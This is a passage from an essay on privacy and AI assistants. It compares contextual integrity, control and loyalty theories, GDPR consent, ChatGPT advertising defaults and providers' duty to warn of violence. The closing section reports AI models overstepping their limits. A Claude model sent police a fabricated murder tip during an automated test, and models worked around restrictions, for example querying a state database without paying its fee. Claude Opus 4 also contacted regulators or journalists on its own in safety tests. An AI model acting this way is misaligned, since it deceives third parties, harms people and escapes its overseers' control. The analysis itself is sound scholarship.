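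That last condition limits the precedent. An executive's broad instruction is safe mainly because a good assistant interprets it according to what the executive wants. A friend handling Robb's sale would have done the same and checked with him before sending anyone to his door. The *Restatement* also forbids agents to use the principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. A human assistant who ignores these limits may be fired or sued.

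Patients sign consent forms for operations they barely understand. Nissenbaum thinks these forms work because patients trust the system around them, including doctors' training, professional codes and oversight by other doctors. Online agreements have had far less such support. She still accepted that notice and consent might be the best approach available while better safeguards developed.

AI assistants already have some safeguards, such as the Sentinel program that checks Muse's actions. Users would have more reason to trust a provider that accepted liability for wrongful disclosures. General consent seems reasonable when the task settles most of the details. A user who lets an assistant give any courier a delivery address knows what will be shared and why, and errors will usually be minor. General consent is much harder to defend when a user tells an assistant to run a whole Marketplace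 account, because the user cannot foresee who will ask for what and cannot take back an address once a stranger has it.

### Specific consent in European law

European law rejects some forms of general consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must give it through a clear affirmative act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. They can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

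"Specific" refers mainly to the purpose. A company that wants to use data for several purposes should let people accept one and refuse another. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, described a retailer that asks customers for a single consent to marketing emails and to sharing their details with other companies in its group. The Board considered this consent invalid because it combined two purposes. It added that a separate consent to sharing would be valid for each partner the retailer had named when it asked.

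Permission to share data with whoever contacts an agent seems unlikely to meet the GDPR's standard for consent. But that standard applies only when a company relies on consent, and the GDPR allows five other legal grounds, including the performance of a contract and a company's legitimate interests. OpenAI's European policy, for instance, cites contract as the ground for processing prompts to produce answers. A provider could similarly argue that sending an address to a buyer is part of the service the user requested and so needs no separate consent.

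The GDPR's purpose limitation applies whichever legal ground a company uses. Companies must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not then use it in ways that are incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on how closely the original and new purposes are linked, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards. A courier that received an address for a delivery would have trouble justifying selling it to an advertiser. This is close to contextual integrity, except that the company states the purposes itself, whereas Nissenbaum starts with the purposes of the social context.

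Notice and choice, the American approach, gives companies more freedom. A company can generally use data as its policy describes unless a particular law forbids it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their promises, but this gives people little protection if the company didn't promise much. Laws such as HIPAA are stricter in particular fields. Many states let residents opt out of targeted advertising, so it can start without their agreement.

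The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, partly to make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop AI. OpenAI's policy for Europe, issued on 24 August 2026, still gave legal grounds for each purpose and promised users that they could withdraw consent. In the same month, Axios' *What happens to the secrets you tell AI* (2026) reported that few rules directly govern chatbots that use people's confidences to influence them or sell them things. Users therefore depend heavily on companies' promises.

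### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI has introduced advertising in ChatGPT under both systems. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an American trial on 9 February for logged-in adults on the Free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription. Someone who asks about recipes, for example, may see an ad for a meal kit below the answer.

Christakis found that OpenAI turned ad personalisation on by default in the American trial. With the setting on, ChatGPT can choose ads using past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. With it off, the choice depends on the current conversation and basic context such as language and general location. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* still described the setting this way, along with a separate switch for past chats and memory.

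This default requires even less of the user than the permission Robb gave, since he at least tapped a button. If an American never opens the settings, months of their conversations may be used to select ads. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about sensitive topics, including health and politics, but that rule determines where an ad appears, not which earlier conversations helped select it.

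OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see chats and receive only aggregate figures, such as total views and clicks. Personalising ads is therefore mainly a new use of information OpenAI already holds, the kind of change Datta wanted a sixth parameter to capture. An advertiser could still learn a little about a user from a click, because it knows what sort of conversation its ad targeted.

A second default does send data to other companies. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reported that OpenAI had turned on marketing cookies for free users and was sharing cookie identifiers and email addresses with partners to promote its own products elsewhere. *WIRED* found the setting on in two free accounts but not for paying users. OpenAI says it first converts each email address into a string of letters and numbers, which partners can match to accounts on their own services.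 OpenAI does not share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose, and users can opt out in their account settings.

In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that ads would reach 31 more countries, including Germany and France. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) reported that the ads would not be personalised at first, and that OpenAI would ask each user to opt in before personalising them. OpenAI's European policy relies on consent for personalised ads and on legitimate interests for generic ones. The October help page still listed personalised ads as initially unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

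Consent also has to be freely given, and European regulators have often doubted that it is when refusing costs money. PPC Land cites research that found consent rates of at least 99% on European sites with payment barriers. It questions whether ChatGPT's free option without ads is a fair alternative, because users who choose it get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. That is a reasonable concern for people who want no ads at all. Free users who only want to avoid personalisation are better off, because OpenAI's policy lets them decline it and see generic ads without the limits of the ad-free option.

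The European arrangement asks for people's consent before using their past chats, but the choice it offers is fairly coarse. The controls described on OpenAI's help page let users exclude all past chats from ad selection, but not just those on certain subjects. A user who didn't mind ads based on old recipes but objected to ads based on a divorce would have to turn off both or keep the divorce out some other way, such as by using a temporary chat. Christakis points out that the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits ads based on profiling with specially protected data, such as information about health or religion, even if the person has consented.

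## Does contextual integrity justify giving users control over each disclosure?

The case against general consent has so far rested on what people can read and foresee, and on what European law requires. A more ambitious argument tries to derive detailed user control from Nissenbaum's theory itself. It has four steps:

1. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on all five parameters.
2. A general consent leaves most of these open.
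3. So a general consent cannot show that any particular disclosure it covers is appropriate.
4. So the user should control each disclosure.

Nissenbaum accepts the first premise. The second is true of Robb's "always allow" permission, though a permission to give couriers a delivery address leaves much less unspecified. The third step follows from the first two. General consent may be one condition that a norm requires, but it cannot substitute for a recipient or an information type that nobody has yet specified.

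The last step does not follow. If the parameters are still open when the user taps "allow", they must be settled before the assistant sends a message, but not necessarily by the user. For example, the designers of an assistant that renews prescriptions could write a rule that lets it send the pharmacy only the patient's name, date of birth and prescription number. The disclosure would conform to the norms of healthcare, even though the user had decided only to order the medicine. Nissenbaum herself took this approach in 2011 when she proposed, as an alternative to notice and consent, that norms specific to each context should limit what websites collect, whom they share it with and on what conditions.

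The argument therefore needs another premise. One possibility is that the user's decision is part of what makes a disclosure appropriate. In that case the assistant would have to ask even if it could predict the answer perfectly, just as a friend who is sure you would lend them your car still has to ask. Another is that the user knows something the assistant doesn't, such as whether anyone will be at home at nine. That is a weaker reason for asking, because it no longer applies once the assistant has a reliable calendar.

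Neither premise is true of every disclosure. Taxpayers have to report their earnings whether or not they want to, and an assistant renewing a prescription already has all the information the pharmacy needs. The user should therefore decide about a disclosure when the norm that governs it requires the user's decision, or when only the user has the relevant facts. How much control this gives users depends on how many disclosures meet either condition.

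### Consent as one condition among many

Nissenbaum treats consent and control as transmission principles, on the same footing as confidentiality, sale and legal duty. She wrote in 2015 that the view of privacy as a right to control information "mistakes one aspect of the right for its entirety". She argued that control matters in relation to particular people, particular types of information and a particular social context, so it cannot define privacy alone. Her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, in passages collected by Internet2, an American university technology consortium, describes the right to privacy as a right to live in a world where people's expectations about the flow of information are mostly met.

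She also notes that consent can be necessary for a flow, sufficient for it, or both, and that it may have to come from someone other than the data subject, such as a parent. This makes it possible to state her disagreement with the control theory exactly. A strict control theorist would accept the following for every flow *f*:

appropriate(*f*) ↔ chosen(*f*)

The double arrow means "if and only if", so the formula makes the data subject's choice both necessary and sufficient for a flow to be appropriate. No flow is appropriate without that choice, and any flow the person chose is appropriate. Nissenbaum accepts that the choice is necessary under some norms and sufficient under some, but holds that it is neither under others. For psychotherapy notes, the patient's choice is generally necessary. For tax information, the person's choice is neither necessary nor sufficient.

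In some settings, she would let users' choices govern every flow. The designers of an app for use among friends, for example, might justifiably adopt the data subject's consent or control as the transmission principle throughout. She offers this as a simplification that is safe only while the setting stays fixed. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed setting. It may write to a friend, a clinic and a tax office in one morning, and a rule that suits the friend would be wrong for the tax office.

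Researchers who use the theory still disagree about how much weight to give individual choice. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) records a discussion between Nissenbaum and others about AI agents. Participants valued contextual integrity because it covers community norms as well as individual consent, and some worried that the word "agent" leads users to overestimate their control and overlook the company's interests. At the same meeting, Kyra Abrams presented unfinished work that treats a person's autonomy over their data as a key condition for an appropriate information flow. If Abrams is right, users could need to decide on many more disclosures than Nissenbaum's examples suggest.

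### The case for control

Control theorists think that Nissenbaum gives too little weight to control, which they consider the most important part of privacy. Their view draws on Westin's definition of privacy and on the work of the American legal philosopher Charles Fried. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quotes Fried's definition of privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". Fried distinguished this control from other people's ignorance. He thought it would be ironic to say that a man alone on a desert island has privacy because nobody knows his secrets.

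Fried also argued that people form friendships and love affairs partly by telling a few others what they keep from everyone else. If everybody knew the same things about a person, that person would have nothing left to confide. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, add that control lets people influence how others see them and protects them from harassment and tyranny. They also assume that autonomy, meaning control over important aspects of one's own life, is valuable in itself. An assistant that always followed social norms but never let its user decide anything would deny the user that autonomy.

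People's privacy needs can also differ from what their society expects. A woman who has left a violent partner may not want a mutual acquaintance to learn her new address, although most people would readily share theirs with an acquaintance. A norm general enough to cover everyone won't account for her situation, and she may not want to explain it to software. If she can refuse the disclosure, she doesn't have to explain. I think this would be the hardest case for a theory of default rules if a good default couldn't itself include a right to refuse.

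The campaigning group Privacy International gives a more political reason for user control. Its *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes a fictional user, Layla, whose assistant asks how she feels after a heated argument the day before. She does not remember letting it keep the microphone on. The group wants users to have granular control over sensors, data and apps. It also wants them to be able to withdraw consent easily, delete what the assistant has used and verify that it respects their settings. It points out that a company can change what data it processes with a single software update. Such a change may violate social norms, and a working off switch lets users stop it.

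Privacy International also asks companies to process data on the user's own device as far as possible, to test their assistants' security and to let outsiders audit how they make money. These measures would protect even people who never open a settings page, and users' choices could not replace them.

Control theories also face a puzzle about possible disclosures. If an assistant could reveal its user's diagnosis at any moment but never does, the user has lost control of the information, yet the diagnosis still seems private. Menges, in *Three Control Views on Privacy*, compares three versions of the theory and prefers the Source Control View. Roughly, it holds that people keep their privacy as long as they are the right kind of source of any information about them that flows. This avoids the puzzle because the assistant hasn't disclosed the diagnosis, so the user still has privacy.

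The Source Control View fits delegation well. A user can be the source of a message that an assistant wrote, provided it reflects what the user wanted. Robb's address went out from his own account, but he was not its source in this sense, because he had never decided to invite the buyer. The view also gives little support for prompting the user about every message. An assistant that reliably acted on its user's wishes could leave the user in control without asking each time, so even a control theorist can reject step 4.

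Evidence about how people feel is harder to use. The essay *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control* draws on social and behavioural science to argue that perceived control is essential to autonomy and a sense of self. But an assistant with fake settings could also make people feel in control. If only that feeling mattered, fake settings would be as good as real ones, which few defenders of control would accept.

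### Hartzog's objection

In *The Case Against Idealising Control*, Hartzog (2018) argues that the pursuit of control has harmed data protection. Hartzog, an American law professor, had earlier campaigned for better privacy settings. He objects partly because companies design the choices they offer. Users can click only on the options in front of them, and many companies profit when users reveal more. Hartzog compares this to letting his children choose between the park and the movies, which makes them feel powerful even though he has left out the pet store, where he doesn't want to go.

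He also thinks control exhausts people. Even if one company built a perfect settings page, its users would still face every other service's settings, and a company can repeat a request until they give in. Finally, he doubts that millions of separate choices can protect something people share, since other people may reveal anyone's information. IAI's *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control* adds that companies use the appeal of control to shift the risks of data collection onto users. Meta's response to Robb is an example of how this could happen, because the mistake starts to look like the user's once a company can reply that its agent asked correctly for permission.

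With language models, an assistant can now take each user's own terms in ordinary words, as Muse did from Robb after the failed sale. Hartzog's view that no company could survive if every user dictated their own terms in an open text box is therefore outdated. But the provider still influences what an instruction achieves, because it trains the model that interprets the words. A menu is also easier for a user to inspect than a model is.

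Hartzog would keep some control, including people's rights to see and delete their data. He wants fewer and better choices, on top of a basic level of protection that applies whatever people choose. He seems right that there should be fewer choices, but this leaves open which ones to keep. Nissenbaum's parameters are more useful here than his general warning, because they can be used to identify the disclosures that are appropriate only if the user chooses to make them.

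### Joining context and control

The Israeli legal scholar Michael Birnhack tried to combine the two theories in a 2011 article, *A Quest for a Theory of Privacy*. He found Nissenbaum's procedure less neutral than it looks, because people who apply it must make value judgements at many stages. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis quotes his remark that the results depend "on the eyes of the beholder". Two evaluators could describe Muse's disclosure by the same five parameters and still disagree if one cared more about quick sales and the other about a seller's say over his own home.

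Birnhack's remedy was to keep the analysis of context and add control as the value that guides it. The evaluator uses the five parameters to describe the flow and identify what has changed, then asks how far the practice lets people decide about their own information. *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (Birnhack, 2026) returns to the idea and argues that control can supply the "missing normative element" in contextual integrity. The two theories may be closer than their defenders suggest. *Unity in Privacy Diversity* compares six well-known accounts of privacy, including Westin's and Nissenbaum's, and finds that each can be understood in the terms of the others.

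The combination helps with bad practices that have become norms. If online marketplaces had passed sellers' addresses to insurers for twenty years, an evaluator asking Birnhack's question would still flag the practice, because the sellers never had a say. But if control were the only value guiding the evaluation, evaluators would have to condemn compulsory tax returns too. Control therefore has to be one value among several, and evaluators still have to weigh it against the others, which is the difficulty Birnhack began with. Nissenbaum's evaluation already includes autonomy, so the combination changes her theory mainly by giving autonomy more weight.

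Birnhack's later article makes a more practical improvement. He accuses the critics of reducing control to notice and consent, and of inferring from consent's failures that control is a bad ideal. He argues that control continues after a company has collected the data, and that the law should create "data meeting points", occasions on which people encounter their data again and can act on it. For an AI assistant, these might be a log of what it has sent, a way to correct what it remembers, and a way to cut off a recipient. Bougiakiotis's *The Case for Control Without Consent in Data Privacy Law* goes further and would abolish consent while keeping people's rights over their data, partly because one person's consent can burden others.

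Continuing control suits information that stays with the provider. A user can delete a diagnosis the assistant has remembered a month later, and the deletion will still do some good. Continuing control suits messages to third parties much less well because the user cannot take them back, so any decision about those disclosures has to come before the assistant sends them.

### Loyalty as a rival explanation

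A user who complains about an assistant may care less about controlling each disclosure than about whether the assistant serves their interests. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) propose that companies should be loyal to the people who trust them with their data and online experiences. They want to prevent self-dealing, in which a company exploits that trust for its own gain. On this account, a broad permission is a problem because the company might use it to serve itself, and many narrow permissions would not help much if the company could exploit those too. In *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023) suggest that such a duty could be the foundation of American privacy law, as fundamental rights are for the European approach.

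Other scholars have applied the idea to AI. Erickson (2026) wants to hold conversational agents to the standard of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in another person's interests. People risk betrayal when they delegate a task to someone with different incentives, and Erickson thinks the same risk arises with software. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that serve the platforms that run them from agents that act for their users.

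Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would place the duty on both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent. The duty would cover the task the user has delegated and rule out undisclosed conflicts of interest. Their main example is Amazon, whose shopping agent draws on a customer's purchases and preferences. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products and profits against alternatives. They argue that disclosing the conflict would not be enough, because a customer may never see the options the agent rejected.

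A proposed law gives a different reason for distrusting general consent. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which, according to Forkast, would impose duties of care and loyalty that users cannot waive. Under such a law, a user who tapped "always allow" would authorise the task without permitting the provider to favour a supplier that paid it. This protection would not require asking the user about each disclosure.

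How much control a loyal assistant gives its user depends on whether loyalty means obedience or serving the user's best interests, a question Richards and Hartzog themselves raise. An obedient assistant does what its user says, which brings loyalty close to control. An assistant that pursues the user's best interests might reveal something the user wanted to hide because it judges that the user would be better off. Warner's draft seems to ask for some of each, since it requires agents to follow instructions and avoid self-dealing. A sensible reading is that a loyal assistant follows clear instructions, acts on its best understanding of the user's wishes when there are none, and asks when it is unsure and a mistake would be serious. Detailed control is then a means of being loyal, and the user gets as much of it as the task requires.

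The comparison with human agents is also imperfect. In law, an agency relationship arises when one person asks another to act, the other agrees, and the first keeps a right of control. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that several parties share control of an AI agent, and that each may build in preferences that conflict with the user's. This is a good reason to put the duty on companies, as Genasci Smith and colleagues do, rather than on the software. It also means a user may not know which company was disloyal.

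### Three cases

The theories have the same implication for Robb's address, so his case doesn't help us choose between them. In each case below, a user has asked an assistant to handle a task, and someone then asks the assistant for a fact the user didn't mention. The table shows what each theory most naturally implies about whether the assistant should reveal it.

| Request | Contextual integrity | Control | Loyalty |
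|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic asks the reason for an appointment | Reveal it | Ask the user, unless the task implied permission | Reveal it |
| A friend asks about test results | Leave it to the user | Leave it to the user | Depends on the meaning of loyalty |
| A seller asks for the buyer's highest price | Withhold it, for indirect reasons | Leave it to the user | Withhold it |

A user with a rash asks the assistant to book a dermatologist, and the receptionist asks what the problem is. Clinics routinely ask this so that they can choose the right doctor and allow enough time. Patients answer in confidence, and their answers serve the purposes of healthcare. Under contextual integrity, the assistant may therefore mention the rash without asking the user first. The theory also explains why the assistant should not send the clinic the user's old messages about a divorce, even though they came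 from the same phone as the information about the rash.

A control theorist could reach the same verdict by treating the request for an appointment as permission to explain the reason. But the user said nothing about the receptionist, so the theorist has to work out what the request implied from what clinics usually ask and what patients usually tell them. In an ordinary errand like this one, the control theory therefore relies on the informational norms that contextual integrity describes, without explaining them itself.

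Control, contextual integrity and loyalty can lead to different verdicts if the user has said, "Don't tell reception what it's about." Most people would think the assistant should obey, even if the clinic then books too short an appointment. Control explains this directly, because adults may decide how much to tell a receptionist and accept the consequences. Contextual integrity can support the same verdict, since patients do sometimes keep the details for the doctor, but an appeal to the purposes of healthcare favors telling reception. Loyalty, understood as serving the user's best interests, could even justify disobeying. Its main contribution is to forbid the assistant to choose a clinic because the clinic pays the assistant's provider.

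**Telling a friend about a diagnosis.** The same user later learns that she has multiple sclerosis. A close friend writes to ask how the tests went, and the assistant, which has permission to answer messages, has read the hospital's letter. Friends often share such news, so neither the recipient nor the type of information is unusual. But the person who is ill usually decides whom to tell. The transmission principle here is the user's own decision about this friend, so contextual integrity requires the assistant to leave that decision to her. This is the requirement that step 4 applies to every disclosure.

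The control theory better explains why the norm deserves respect. The user may want to tell her sister first, or to wait until she can talk about it calmly. Confiding is also something she does for the friendship, and if an assistant replied automatically, her friend would learn the fact without her having confided it. Nissenbaum could explain much of this by appealing to the purposes of friendship, but to spell out those purposes she would have to describe the value of a person's choice. Register and colleagues treat access, control and contextual integrity as complementary accounts of different values, and this case supports that view.

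An assistant devoted to its user's best interests might tell the friend at once because it predicts that the friend would be a great help. That would seriously wrong the user even if the prediction were correct. A standard of loyalty is adequate only if it includes respect for the user's authority over her own news, and that requirement comes from the control theory. Her choice has to specify the recipients and the subject, but she doesn't have to approve each message. For example, she could tell the assistant that her sister and two named friends may know, and it could then answer their questions for months.

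**Concealing a highest price.** Suppose an assistant is buying a used bicycle. Its user would pay up to $900, and the seller would accept anything from $700. At a price of *p* dollars, the buyer gains 900 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 700. The total is always:

(900 − *p*) + (*p* − 700) = 200

If they settle halfway, at $800, each gains $100. If the seller learns the buyer's limit and holds out for $890, the buyer gains $10 and the seller $190. The disclosure has moved $90 from the buyer to the seller without changing their combined gain.

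Buyers are customarily allowed to keep their price limit to themselves, so an assistant that revealed it unasked would depart from a norm. But contextual integrity offers little reason to keep that norm. The buyer loses what the seller gains, and the bicycle is sold either way, so the disclosure does not obviously undermine the purposes of commerce. Secrecy can even prevent good sales when both sides bluff for too long. One could reply that people would stop using agents that gave away their limits, but this explains the buyer's simple complaint only indirectly.

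Loyalty explains the complaint directly, because the assistant was working for the buyer and was not supposed to be neutral. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a loyal agent as one that puts its user's interests above those of the other parties. The same idea applies to Muse's $100 error with Robb's minimum price. It also makes one danger clearer than either of the other theories does. If a marketplace ran the buyer's assistant and took 5% of each sale, it would earn more when its own customer got a worse deal, making $44.50 at $890 but only $40 at $800.

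The assistant doesn't need to ask the user here, since almost every buyer would give the same answer. Control matters for the exceptions, such as a buyer who is dealing with a friend and would rather state their real limit than haggle. Contextual integrity matters for setting limits on the assistant's loyalty to its user. Falsely telling the seller that the user had only $720 would serve the user's interests at least as well as silence. But honesty is one of the values of the marketplace, so its norms can protect the buyer's silence without permitting the lie.

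## When should the user's choice not decide what is revealed?

An assistant buying a bicycle may withhold its user's price limit from the seller but must not lie about it, even if the user wants it to. The seller has a claim to honest dealing that the user cannot waive. Other people often have a much larger stake than the seller in what an assistant reveals. They may have written the messages it reads, or be in danger from the user.

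### Other people's messages

Suppose a woman emails a friend that she has had a miscarriage and asks him to tell nobody. A year later he connects his inbox to an assistant and lets it answer routine mail. Under contextual integrity, her request still applies to anything he does with the news, even though the account is his. He may not repeat it to their colleagues, so his assistant may not either, whatever permissions he has granted.

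Contextual integrity does not require a user to ask other people about every use of their information. A guest who mentions a nut allergy expects the host to tell the restaurant, so the host's assistant can pass it on when it books the table. An assistant that sorts patients' email for a doctor does the work of a secretary. HIPAA requires a company that handles such records for a doctor to sign a contract limiting what it does with them.

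It is more doubtful that the provider should receive the messages when they are personal. Most people know that email companies scan for spam, but few would expect the company that makes a friend's software to store what they wrote. Grantham-Philips reported that users of dots, OpenAI's "always on" agents, can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but that this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. OpenAI lets people ask it to delete their personal data, but the woman in the example would first have to find out that OpenAI had it.

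A pure control theory has to specify whose control counts. Westin gave the claim to the people the information is about, which would make the woman's consent necessary and her friend's insufficient. That rule is hard to apply to messages about several people. Suppose a user wants a summary of a group chat that contains facts about 20 people, and each of them would agree with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 agree is:

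0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A single refusal would block the summary almost two-thirds of the time, even though nearly everyone was willing. A control theorist could reply that people give up control when they press "send", but then the woman could not complain if her friend told the whole office, and control would protect her no better than secrecy does.

A better reply is that she gave up control only on certain terms. This reply works well in the miscarriage case, because she stated her terms. Most people don't state any, so the theorist has to fill them in with what friends normally expect of each other, and those expectations are informational norms.

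The conflict is sharper in end-to-end encrypted messaging, because the service has promised everyone in a conversation that only their devices can turn the messages into readable text. An assistant needs that text, as de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues point out in *AI Assistants*. The promise holds if the model runs on the user's phone, but when they wrote, phones could run only lightweight models, and harder requests had to go to a server.

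Software can in principle compute on data without decrypting it, for instance by adding two encrypted numbers, but this is far too slow for large models. Sealed hardware, designed to hide data even from the company that owns it, is already practical. De Alfaro and colleagues still reject it as a substitute for encryption, since it depends on different manufacturers and researchers keep finding flaws in it. They would also ban training shared models on encrypted messages, because a model may reproduce its training data for strangers.

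They recommend that assistants in encrypted apps stay off until a user opts in. That protects the person who sees the prompt, but not the other people in the chat. In 2025, WhatsApp partly addressed this with a setting that any participant can turn on to stop the others from exporting the chat or using its messages in AI features. Such a setting can't restrict an agent outside the app, such as Muse, which could read Signal messages from Android notifications. Apple announced in October 2026 that it would add controls to the Mac because agents could reach mail and messages without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Apple's concern was for the agent's own user, and people who had written to that user would still not be asked.

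The transmission principle in these cases is confidentiality. The correspondents sometimes agree to it explicitly, but more often they rely on what friends or patients usually expect. One of them cannot waive it for the other by connecting an app.

### Warning someone of danger

Keeping a confidence is harder to defend when somebody may die. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that when its systems detect a user planning to harm other people, trained reviewers read the conversation and can refer it to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

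The following month OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. If reviewers see signs that a linked teenager is in acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parents, and it may involve the emergency services if it cannot reach them and a life is in danger. In 2026 it added Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose another adult for OpenAI to alert about a serious risk of suicide. The contact must accept the role first, and the alert does not include a transcript.

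Other providers' policies have tended to be more general. Google's policy on government requests allows the company to give an agency information if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows disclosures to protect people's safety, and its consumer app, which is for adults only, directs users who seem at risk to crisis helplines. When a policy only permits disclosure, users cannot tell from it when to expect one. Meta announced in February 2026 that it was building alerts for parents whose teenagers try to discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI. Christakis found that all five providers he studied reserve the right to have people read conversations, but that only Google's Gemini had a warning in its interface against entering anything users would not want a reviewer to see.

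A public dispute over OpenAI's threshold began after an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June over messages describing gun violence, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, which some of them wanted to do. OpenAI decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk, and it contacted the police only after the shooting.

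OpenAI defended its caution by arguing that reporting people too readily can distress young users and their families and intrude on their privacy. Canadian ministers were not satisfied. OpenAI then told the government that it had loosened its criteria. It said that a case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time, and that it would have reported the account under the new rules. It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the home over concerns about the killer's mental health, and had once removed guns and later returned them.

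Psychotherapists have faced the same choice for decades. In August 1969, a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff. He killed her that October. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person or calling the police. Some American states now require therapists to act, and others only permit them to.

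The court did not require the danger to be imminent. More than two months passed between the student's threat and the murder, and about eight months between OpenAI's ban and the shooting. A strict imminence test could have excluded both cases.

One of the dissenting judges, William Clark, argued that the duty would cause more violence than it prevented, because dangerous people would avoid treatment or stop confiding in their therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted such duties and estimated that mandatory ones raised homicides by about 5%. The figure is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, but it is a reason to take Clark's argument seriously. His argument may apply even more strongly to chatbots, since some people confide in them because they can't face telling a human. Christakis adds that uncertainty about confidentiality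 already leads users to censor themselves.

Unlike a therapist, a provider also has to find a few dangerous people among millions of users, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that an automated filter detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The filter finds 99 attackers and flags about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. Human reviewers can dismiss most of the innocent ones, such as novelists and people describing a video game. But reviewers have only the text to go on, whereas a therapist can ask another question or see the patient again.

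A possible victim, however, has never agreed to bear the risk and usually doesn't know about it. People who threaten to kill someone have a weak claim to others' help in keeping the threat secret. Providers also have fewer alternatives than therapists, who can arrange more treatment or a stay in hospital. A provider can close the account, but the danger remains and the provider can no longer monitor it.

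Contextual integrity requires weighing the interests, values and purposes involved, and I think this supports a narrow exception to confidentiality. A provider should warn the police when a human reviewer has found a credible threat to other people, and send only what they need to act on it. The case for calling the police about an adult's suicidal thoughts is weaker, because the person at risk is also the person whose confidence would be broken, and a visit from armed officers can make things worse. Trusted Contact suits that situation better, because the user chooses the recipient while well, and the provider decides whether to alert that person when the user may not be able to.

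In all these cases, the transmission principle is preventing serious harm. Courts and legislatures set the rules for therapists, but AI providers have largely set their own, and OpenAI was able to change its rules in the weeks after a shooting without asking its users.

### Reports an assistant makes on its own

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. Claude began, "I may have information regarding this case." It said it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

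Anthropic described the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on several kinds of misbehaviour by its models. In an automated test, the model had been inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

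According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website contained no description of the killer that anyone could have matched. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have replied. Anthropic said Claude appeared to have been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but that further analysis might change this view.

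The police were less concerned with the model's aims. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026), they objected that the model had presented an invention as coming from "a person with knowledge of a homicide". The police's own system had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets such information. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October and met them the next day, but according to a note on Anthropic's report, it shared the finding on 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

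Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. That fits some of the other cases, such as a model that used an access token to query a state agency's database without paying the fee. It fits the tip poorly, because no restriction prevented the model from submitting it. Anthropic's engineers had listed what the model must not do, but the list did not cover this. Barth and colleagues' formal rule, which forbids any flow of information that no norm permits, would have stopped the model from submitting the form. The gap was not unique to this website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

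User control could not have helped because there was no user. Although the model did not leak a secret, the information flow was inappropriate because a tip line exists to collect what witnesses know, and a false account can waste detectives' time, give a grieving family false hope or cast suspicion on someone who lives on that street.

A true report would be a harder case. In Anthropic's 2025 safety tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists without asking anyone when testers gave it access to email, evidence of serious fraud and instructions to act boldly. An employee who did the same might deserve praise. But a model has usually seen only a few documents and may not be able to check them, and someone can fool it by planting false ones. False accusations repeated across millions of conversations would also do far more harm than one employee's mistake.

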